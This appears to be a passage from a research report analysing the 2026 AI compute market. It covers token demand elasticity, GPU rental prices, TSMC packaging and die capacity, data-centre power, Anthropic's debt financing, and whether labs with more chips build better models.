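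The comparison is also partly circular, because falling token prices caused some of the tenfold growth. If efficiency rose 2.9-fold and providers passed all of the gain on in lower prices, then with a price elasticity of 1.5, token demand would have grown only twofold without the gain, well below the growth in capacity. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would have grown almost sixfold. If efficiency gains then sped up to fivefold a year, demand for chips would grow 4.4-fold a year with the higher elasticity, faster than supply, and 2.6-fold with the lower one. Subtracting expected efficiency gains from a fixed forecast of token growth assumes that cheaper tokens attract no new use.

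Token counts can rise even when people don't give AI more jobs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the number of tokens in an average agent request nearly tripled between March and October 2026.

Growth seems to have accelerated since Epoch AI's estimate. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, found that OpenRouter's weekly tokens tripled in the six months to February 2026, to almost 10 trillion, a rate of about ninefold a year. By October the weekly total was 164 trillion, according to Zhang and colleagues, about sixteen times the February figure. OpenRouter's customers switch models easily and many build agents, so the market as a whole may have grown more slowly.

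### Signs of scarcity in 2026

Epoch AI expected a crunch to make large models more expensive while everyday users moved to small ones. Model prices in the summer of 2026 fitted this prediction fairly well. Tunguz (2026), in *There's not enough AI*, noted that Anthropic was charging $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship Gemini model had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. The more expensive models were also better, so scarcity may not fully explain their higher prices.

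On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest new model, by about 80 per cent and that of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent, but left the price of the flagship, Sol, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions both efficiency and pressure from cheap Chinese models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that better low-level software helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent and that other experiments made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. Together, these gains would lower costs by about 30 per cent at most, so they can't account for the cut to Luna's price. OpenAI also said it still needed more compute to meet demand.

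Rents for chips are a more direct measure of scarcity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40 per cent. Most observers had expected the price to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in the market, but other sources also recorded increases later in the year.

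정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that H100 rental prices rose 22 per cent within a month on Ornn, a compute-trading platform. According to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two more measures of H100 rental prices.

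| Date | Type of price | Dollars per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.35 |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn rental price | 3.28 |
| From 1 October 2026 | Nebius on-demand list price | 4.50 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Transactions with specialised cloud companies | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised price | 3.53 |

These figures come from different measures and can't be read as a single series. In the same week of October, the median advertised price was 29 per cent above the price in actual transactions. List prices also lag, because providers usually change them only when nearly all their chips are in use or too many are idle. Changes within a single measure are more reliable, and all three measures available here rose, by between 17 and 38 per cent. Some of that rise came from the supply side, because more expensive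 memory raised the price of new servers and led some operators to delay or abandon clusters.

The market remained tight but uneven at the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. H100 and H200 prices rose over the week. Buyers may also pay very different prices for the same chip. Tunguz found in April that the gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers had more than doubled since September 2025.

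Rationing was less uniform than the rise in rents. When Anthropic limited use at peak hours in the spring, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, Axios reported. Anthropic had partly chosen to risk a shortage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and signalled that he would rather lose customers for a while than buy too much. Anthropic's limits are therefore poor evidence of a shortage across the industry, and OpenAI's closure of Sora is even weaker evidence.

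Anthropic later paid heavily to catch up. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) attributes Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute to timing, because customers are ready before the cheaper capacity under long contracts is available. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by about $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so the increase in spending equaled nearly four fifths of the increase in revenue.

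*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. The slower growth could reflect weaker demand or too few chips to serve willing customers. Anthropic's willingness to pay a premium for immediate capacity suggests a chip shortage, though some of that capacity may have gone to research.

### Estimates of the elasticity of demand

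Whether efficiency gains contributed to the rise in rents depends on the elasticity of demand.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how token demand responds to price, using open models that several cloud companies sell on OpenRouter at different prices. They compared the companies' daily token sales. Since each company offers the same model, differences in model quality can't explain why a cheaper seller gets more business. Across 32,539 observations, a price 1 per cent lower went with 1.11 per cent more tokens sold. The standard error of 0.22 implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the estimate isn't clearly above 1.

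The elasticity estimate also measures the demand facing one seller. A customer who switches to a cheaper seller of the same model adds nothing to total demand, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. OpenRouter widens this gap by automatically sending some requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues concluded that a Jevons paradox was unlikely in the short run, but they left open that companies might respond much more over several years.

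The prices of individual models hardly ever change, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices do move, and followed 20 such products for 27 weeks. To separate the effect of price from that of popularity, he used the number and quality of competing products, which affect what a seller can charge. The average elasticity was 0.78 when he assumed that the total market was twice OpenRouter's size, and 1.10 when he assumed that it was 1.5 times OpenRouter's size.

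Both of Lisk's figures are again for single products. In his main model, if every seller cut prices by 1 per cent at once, total use on OpenRouter would rise by only about 0.1 per cent. This estimate isn't reliable either, because he assumed that OpenRouter's share of the market never changes, but it shows how far a product's elasticity can be from the market's.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, also describes overall demand as inelastic, but reports that people found so many new uses for some very cheap, fast models that total token consumption rose. Comparisons between models hide some of the effect of price, however, because expensive models tend to be better.

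A promotion in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers could buy Luna and Terra at half price. From 30 July, OpenAI's own price cuts brought the total discounts to 90 per cent for Luna and 60 per cent for Terra. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and that of Terra 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, which OpenAI had launched on the same day as the other two but did not discount, rose only 1.1-fold. It also jumped when Sol went to half price on 17 August.

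These results imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra if the full discounts are treated as having applied from the start. Spending on Luna rose by roughly 40 per cent, and spending on Terra more than doubled. But about three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies. Most rival developers still sold more tokens than before, which suggests the discounts created some new use, although the platform was growing fast and rivals might have grown more without the discounts.

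OpenRouter also reports that nearly a third of the customers who tried the discounted models kept using them afterwards. OpenAI's own price cuts were still in place, however, so these customers weren't paying the original prices. A discount also affects the number of chips needed differently from an efficiency gain. Luna's price fell by 90% without a comparable fall in the compute used per token, so the fourteenfold rise in use must have required many more chips.

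None of these studies establishes an elasticity above 1 for the whole market. Estimates for single products fall both above and below 1, and demand across the whole market should be less elastic than demand for single products. SemiAnalysis thinks demand is relatively inelastic for now, because companies get back five to ten times what they spend on AI tools. If that is right, the scarcity of 2026 came from rapid growth in what people wanted to do with AI, and efficiency gains eased it. No one has yet measured the long-run elasticity, which matters more for chip purchases over several years.

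### Why a 2024 forecast expected no shortage

In *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power*, written for a consultancy's think tank, the BCG Henderson Institute, Azhar, Candelon and colleagues (2024) had argued that such a shortage was unlikely. Even with deliberately high assumptions about demand and moderate ones about supply, they projected that inference for generative AI would need only about 34 per cent of the AI compute in data centres by 2028. They expected computing power to remain affordable and widely available.

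Their supply forecast has held up well. They expected chips to perform about 4 × 10³⁰ operations in 2028, assuming 50 per cent utilisation. At the same utilisation, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could perform about 5 × 10²⁹ operations a year. If capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, it will pass the level they forecast for 2028 in the second half of 2027.

Azhar and colleagues greatly underestimated how heavily some people would use AI. They forecast that a typical employee at a company using AI would run one automated workflow a day, which would use 500,000 tokens in 2025 and 2 million by 2028. In the spring of 2026, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, according to Epoch AI, or more than 23 million each per day. Meta is an unusually heavy user, but its staff were already using almost 12 times the amount forecast for 2028. Azhar and colleagues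 did correctly expect agents to account for most of the demand.

But they overestimated the size of models. They expected that by 2028 agents would run on models that use about 3 trillion parameters per token, and ordinary prompts on models that use 5 trillion. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion, and Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude's Opus 4 models use 450 billion. The much lower compute per token may have offset most or all of the additional tokens, so their estimate of total inference compute isn't obviously too low.

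The larger mistake was to compare inference with the whole supply of AI chips, because other work needs those chips too. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 2.8 times as much on R&D compute as on inference. If every developer kept to that ratio and inference used 34 per cent of supply, R&D would need another 94 per cent, and the total would be well above the existing supply. The ratio will probably fall as sales grow, but even if R&D used only as much compute as inference, the two would take up two thirds of the world's AI compute, leaving a third for all other uses, such as ranking advertisements and recommending videos.

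SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that the newest and largest racks were best for serving big models, while older H100s remained good value for training. Azhar and colleagues had also believed nearly the opposite, that inference would be easier to supply because it could run on less specialised chips, including those in laptops and phones. An annual world total also doesn't show shortages at particular companies.

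The forecast advised businesses to prepare for computing power that was cheaper by orders of magnitude. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. But an hour on an H100 cost more in 2026 than it did when, based on the forecast, the chip might have been expected to be nearly obsolete. The forecast identified a lack of electricity for the chips as the most likely threat to its prediction.

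## Supply-chain and finance data: what limits the growth of compute

The 2024 forecast singled out electricity, but a chip passes through several other stages before it needs power. A company such as Nvidia designs it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that supplies the die with data. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging, mainly using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The finished chip needs a building with a power connection, and someone has to fund all of this before any customer pays. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these stages.

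### Dies, packaging and memory

One way to identify the input that most limits AI chip production is to compare how much of each input AI chips already use. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. An AI company could in principle get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but there were few buyers outside AI to outbid for packaging.

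Epoch AI estimated these shares by inferring the number of chips from the companies' revenue and multiplying it by the silicon, memory and packaging that each type of chip needs. It compared the totals with supply when factories would have been using each input, about 16 weeks before shipment for dies and 8 weeks for packaging. Many of these numbers are guesses, since TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but the errors are unlikely to be large enough to close the gap between 12 and 90 per cent.

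The two high shares measure different things, however. Epoch AI calculated the packaging share as a fraction of capacity, which suggests that the lines were nearly full. But Epoch AI calculated the HBM share as a fraction of the market in dollars, and AI chips could take 90 per cent of HBM sales even in a glut, because few other products use HBM. The case for a memory shortage therefore depends on other evidence. Micron estimated that the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though that growth reflects both higher prices and higher volumes. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years in the industry, and Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint at that point.

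The same companies also make memory for smartphones, cars and games consoles, and in 2025 demand for AI chips drove up prices in all of these industries, according to Epoch AI. AI companies are evidently outbidding phone makers for memory, so they have more room to grow than HBM output alone would suggest.

Packaging has expanded very quickly. The table combines the estimates Epoch AI used for 2023 to 2025 with later ones from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of Taiwanese reporting. The growth rates use the midpoint of each range, and the last one assumes TSMC reaches its target at the end of 2028.

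| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (estimate) | 130,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | 1.4-fold |

New compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year and packaging 1.9-fold, so each packaged wafer must have carried about a third more compute every year. If that improvement continues while packaging grows only 1.4-fold, new compute will grow about 1.9-fold a year. Other companies may make up part of the packaging shortfall. CNA's *台積電:先進封裝產能吃緊 樂見廠商投入新技術* (2026) reported that in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called packaging capacity very tight and welcomed other firms' new packaging technologies. AsiaAI.FYI describes chip designers looking to Amkor, UMC and Intel for packaging.

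By the middle of 2026, dies were short too. TSMC had raised its capacity for 3-nanometre chips, one of its most advanced types, to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month, but still could not meet demand. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) forecast that prices would rise 15 per cent in the second half of the year. In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that capacity for 3-nanometre chips, 2-nanometre chips and CoWoS packaging was still short, and that Nvidia and Apple were taking most of it.

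AI chips could use 12 per cent of advanced dies one year and run short of them the next partly because the 12 per cent covers several generations of manufacturing. Most AI chips in 2025 used older generations, but newer designs such as Google's seventh TPU have moved to 3 nanometres, where they compete directly with Apple for capacity. Packaging had also limited how many dies chip designers could use, so they needed more as TSMC doubled its packaging lines.

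"We are trying not to become the bottleneck," TSMC's Wei told reporters in June, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. TSMC plans a record $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending in 2026 and has nearly 25 building projects under way, as 张, in *台积电法说会*, reported from its October results call. A second factory in Arizona, already built and now receiving its equipment, will start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. An additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan won't start production until the first half of 2028. Chips take 16 weeks to go from die to shipment, so AI companies will get few from that factory before the middle of that year.

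### Electricity and buildings

Data centres have so far kept up surprisingly well. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The ratio between the two growth rates is 1.4, which matches the 40 per cent annual improvement in the energy efficiency of leading chips. The largest sites are a poor guide to the average one, but OpenAI's total capacity has also grown quickly. It rented 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

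Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of AI chips draws roughly as much power as it did before. Power use therefore grows about as fast as spending on chips, even though the chips are becoming more efficient.

A shortage of power or buildings could leave chips piling up in warehouses. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, cut the time between delivery and first revenue from about three months in the spring of 2025 to a matter of weeks late in the year, which suggests its chips are not piling up. Nobody knows whether this is true worldwide. The estimate that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running assumes that installation takes one quarter. If it takes two, only about 12 million were running. A shortage of sites also might not leave chips in warehouses, because sensible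 buyers don't order chips they have nowhere to put. It would instead reduce orders at TSMC, but those orders exceed what TSMC can make.

Good sites are still scarce. Epoch AI notes that an empty field is no substitute for a site with a large power connection, completed grid work, permits and equipment on order. Anthropic is housing its Google chips at five sites, partly because no single developer could prepare that much power capacity as quickly. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, which is about as long as a new chip factory takes.

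### Two growth rates for the same chips

Epoch AI has published two annual growth figures for the world's AI compute. Total capacity grows about 3.3-fold (90 per cent interval 2.7 to 4.1), while the capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold. These figures look contradictory, because a total cannot grow faster than the additions to it for long.

The two figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. The 3.3-fold figure comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, although Epoch AI describes it as growth in total capacity. The 2.5-fold figure, from Epoch AI in October 2026, uses sales since 2024. It leaves out 2023, when ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100 set off a rush of orders and quarterly additions grew at a rate of about sixfold a year.

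The total can also outgrow the additions for a few years after a surge. Here is an invented example in which new capacity grows sixfold in the second year and 2.5-fold in every later one:

| Year | New capacity | Total at the end of the year | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 93.8 | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

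After the surge, total capacity is still small compared with what factories now produce, so it grows faster than production until the two rates converge. The real figures have followed this pattern. Total capacity tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The lower rate is therefore the better guide to the next few years, though it may be slightly too low because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

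The choice of rate matters a good deal. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three more years at 2.5-fold would give about 310 million, and at 3.3-fold about 720 million. AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so spending on new capacity would have to grow 1.9-fold a year in the first case and 2.5-fold in the second. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. After three more years it would be about $7 trillion at the lower rate and $16 trillion at the higher one. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, which isn't quite enough for either. (The arithmetic is rough. New capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025 on a 70 per cent rise in spending, when these assumptions would have given 2.2-fold.)

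On these figures, physical supply may limit the growth of compute today, but money is likely to become a limit before the end of the decade. Some people in the industry think it already is.

### Whether money is the real limit

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article on The Information, puts the cost of meeting demand for data centres at almost $7 trillion. It derives this from Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs up to $50 billion and McKinsey's projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The article draws on a discussion with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which all buy chips with borrowed money and rent them out. Charles Fisher, Lambda's chief financial officer, who used to raise money for cable networks, said lenders are warier of AI chips because companies expect a chip to lose its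 value over about six years, while a cable network lasts decades. Lenders also worry that only a handful of giant customers will ever want the capacity. Fisher thinks both worries are mistaken.

The executives have an interest in persuading lenders, and their remarks were milder than the headline. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets "will always have money" to build for customers with good credit. Fisher himself thought the difficulty could be less about capital than about "choreography", because data centres take years to build and customers appear much sooner. These remarks suggest that capital is short for companies without a creditworthy customer. Nebius solved that problem by having Meta promise to buy any capacity Nebius could not sell to others.

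Anthropic is a harder test because it wanted a very large amount of capacity when it had little revenue. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so they never have much more at risk than the equipment could secure. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale, and must then cover remaining losses on most of the debt,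 up to a reported $29 billion.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Backed by Broadcom | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 point above US Treasury bonds |
| A2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

Lenders wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest to lend without Broadcom's promise. That is an upper bound on the promise's value, because A2 debt is also repaid before B debt. If Anthropic had to pay the higher rate on all $24 billion, it would owe an extra $660 million a year in interest. By the autumn of 2026 it was spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, so the extra interest would have added less than 2 per cent. A lab that pays a heavy premium for chips that are available immediately would be unlikely to give up a gigawatt of capacity to avoid that increase.

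Another $15.2 billion of debt financed the buildings, which total 1.43 gigawatts across five sites. Developers own the sites and lease them to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which leases them to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In exchange for its support at Lake Mariner, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The Lake Mariner debt still pays 7.75 per cent interest, two percentage points more than the backed debt on the chips. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for the risk of construction delays and for the limits on Google's support, which begins only when the lease does.

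Epoch AI's judgement that financing is not the immediate obstacle seems right for Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic's case is weaker evidence about later years. Broadcom backed all but 13 per cent of the chip debt, so the loans mostly show that investors trust Broadcom. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would mean about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of it to keep the same proportions. Lenders are most likely to need that backing if demand for AI collapses and Anthropic defaults, but Broadcom's own chip sales would collapse at the same time, which would weaken its promise.

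Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits, but that is ending. By May 2026 capital spending was taking most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI. In June it found that capital spending at five of them was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Their free cash flow would then be negative.

If anything, negative cash flow would show that these companies can still get money, not that they are short of it, since something has to cover the difference. But the longer it lasted, the more they would depend on lenders and shareholders, who can withdraw their support in less time than TSMC takes to finish a factory. Compute would keep growing even if they did. If spending levelled off after the fifth year of the invented example, and better chips alone raised new capacity by 30 per cent a year, total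 compute would still grow 1.8-fold in the next year and 1.6-fold in the year after.

Worldwide, the growth of compute in 2026 was limited by how fast companies could build factories and data centres, while finance mostly decided which buyers got the chips. If buyers had been unable to raise enough money, factories would have had idle lines and chip prices would have fallen. Instead, the factories were full, TSMC was raising prices, and rents for old chips were going up. TSMC also has plenty of money, with revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter and a gross margin of 66.4 per cent, according to 张.

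### Why prices move before quantities

The speed at which supply responds determines what an efficiency gain does to the market for chips. Suppose chipmakers produce *η* per cent more for each 1 per cent rise in price. With demand as in the economic theory above, a gain in efficiency by a factor of *A* multiplies the price of a chip-hour by

*A*^((*e* − 1)/(*e* + *η*))

and the number of chip-hours by the same factor raised to the power *η*. If supply cannot respond at all, *η* is zero and the whole effect falls on the price. As *η* grows, more of it falls on quantity. For a tripling of efficiency, the price of a chip-hour and the number of them change as follows:

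| Response of supply, *η* | Price if *e* = 1.5 | Quantity if *e* = 1.5 | Price if *e* = 0.5 | Quantity if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

Nobody has measured *η* for AI chips, but the construction dates suggest how it depends on the time suppliers have to respond. Within a quarter it is close to zero for the industry, though not for a single buyer. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful model. TSMC can give one customer more of its lines within months, as it recently did for Amazon's chip designers, but while the lines are full, another customer has to wait. Over a year or so,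 TSMC can add packaging capacity and finish factories that are already standing. A larger increase in supply has to wait for plants like the one in Tainan.

If demand is elastic, an efficiency gain discovered at the end of 2026 would therefore make chips more expensive through most of 2027 and more plentiful only later. In the meantime, labs that own chips or hold long contracts would benefit, as would the companies that control the supply-chain bottlenecks. Supply-chain sources told Chen (2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*) that TSMC had become more explicit about its bargaining power. But TSMC still seems to charge less than buyers would pay, since otherwise it would not need to ration its production capacity, so its prices do not reflect the full shadow price of compute.

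Slow supply can also deepen a fall in chip prices. If demand is inelastic, efficiency gains lower the price, and factories already under construction will still open and lower it further. This makes planning a factory very uncertain. A factory that TSMC approves today has to suit the market two years from now, when efficiency may be nine times higher if it triples each year. That gain alone would triple the demand for chips at a given price if the elasticity is 1.5, but cut it by two thirds if the elasticity is 0.5.

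## Comparisons between labs with more and fewer chips

While chip factories are running at capacity, a lab that gets more chips leaves fewer for its rivals. If compute determines who can build the best models, the labs with the most chips should lead, and those cut off from chips should fall behind. Testing this requires estimating how much compute each lab has.

### Compute at the five best-supplied labs

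Epoch AI estimated how much computing power labs had at the end of 2025, counting rented chips as well as owned ones. The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable, because the company had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI used the power needs of Nvidia's chips and an assumption about which ones OpenAI used to calculate a total of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 400,000 a year earlier. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies a similar number at plausible rental prices. Neither method counts the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add a quarter to the total.

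Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for the company, which also rents chips from Google and at other Amazon sites. xAI had about 550,000 at its two Colossus data centres in Memphis, and smaller sites may have brought its total to between 600,000 and 700,000.

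Google and Meta are harder to compare because many of their chips do other work. Google had perhaps 4 million H100-equivalents running, but about half served its cloud business, which includes companies that pay to use its Gemini models. Google DeepMind shared the other half with search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took slightly under half of Google's total. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and in mid-2025 outside analysts thought that half of its compute went to recommending posts and advertisements. Meta has since moved more towards frontier models.

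Here are these estimates beside the scores of some leading 2025 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Epoch AI lists them:

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | perhaps just under 2 million | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Grok 4 | 147.4 |
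| Meta | probably less than OpenAI | none in contention | |

The four labs with scores rank in the same order by score as by compute. But four labs is a very small sample, and the margin of error on GPT-5.2's score (149 to 157) includes the scores of the models ranked just above and below it. Meta owned more chips than OpenAI rented and was still trying to catch up.

### Did the chips or the models come first?

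Anthropic is hard to fit into a simple ranking of labs by compute. Its cloud bill in 2024 and 2025 was just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's, yet its Claude Opus 4.5 scored practically the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 when both were released in November 2025. In the following quarter, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and it used the money to buy compute, soon at several times the previous year's rate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on an index that tracks progress over time.

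A comparison of labs in late 2026 would find a leader with an enormous supply of compute, but much of that supply came after its good models and because of them. A correlation between chips and capability at any one date therefore exaggerates the effect of chips. Anthropic's success suggests that other things can outweigh a twofold difference in compute, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant. Its rivals had well over a million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic itself had perhaps 60 to 70 per cent of OpenAI's capacity.

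The compute used in final training runs is an even poorer guide to the ranking. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. Both estimates are speculative, but if they are even roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute in its final run, while OpenAI had more than twice as much compute in total and could run many more experiments.

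The best statistical case for compute comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute. The paper compares Llama 2 70B, the top model early in its data, with GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. Between the two, the log-odds of a correct answer on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning rose by 2.5. Here is how the paper divides the rise:

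| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods that all developers share | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |

The first figure depends on an outsider's guess that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the true number were a tenth of that, the contribution of compute would fall to about 2.1. The researchers also ran a separate regression on the major developers' larger models, in which compute has a weaker effect. With both the lower number and the weaker effect, the contribution falls to about 1.3, or half of the rise. The researchers still found compute to be the largest factor when they repeated the analysis without the outsider's guesses, but their data leave out reasoning models and end in March 2025.

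### Why xAI rented its chips to a competitor

xAI, which had merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, gave up a large part of its compute when it made its deal with Anthropic in May. Colossus 1 alone was nearly half of what it had at the end of 2025. A lab that was short of chips would hardly have parted with so many, so at first sight the deal is evidence that compute was not what held xAI back.

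Part of the explanation is technical. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg account that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because data took too long to travel between them and the chips didn't match. A count of H100-equivalents therefore overstated how much compute xAI could use to train Grok. Anthropic had less need to connect the site to others, at least for serving customers, because a data centre can answer requests by itself. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks three motives probably all played a part in the deal: Anthropic's shortage of capacity, a real talent at xAI for building data centres, and a wish to improve SpaceX's accounts before it listed its shares.

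Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months. SpaceX told investors that the deal let it make money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters. The rent would be about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent if it covered only Colossus 1. But Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2, and if that part was equally large, the price was about $2.85, still above the $2.35 for one-year contracts in March.

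At first either side could leave the deal quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk writing in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". xAI apparently wanted to be able to take its chips back. The companies later extended the deal, and under the terms Anthropic filed in October, neither can give notice before January 2027. According to *Anthropic披露* (钛媒体, 2026), the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December, and Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion in total. The monthly rent would then nearly equal Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

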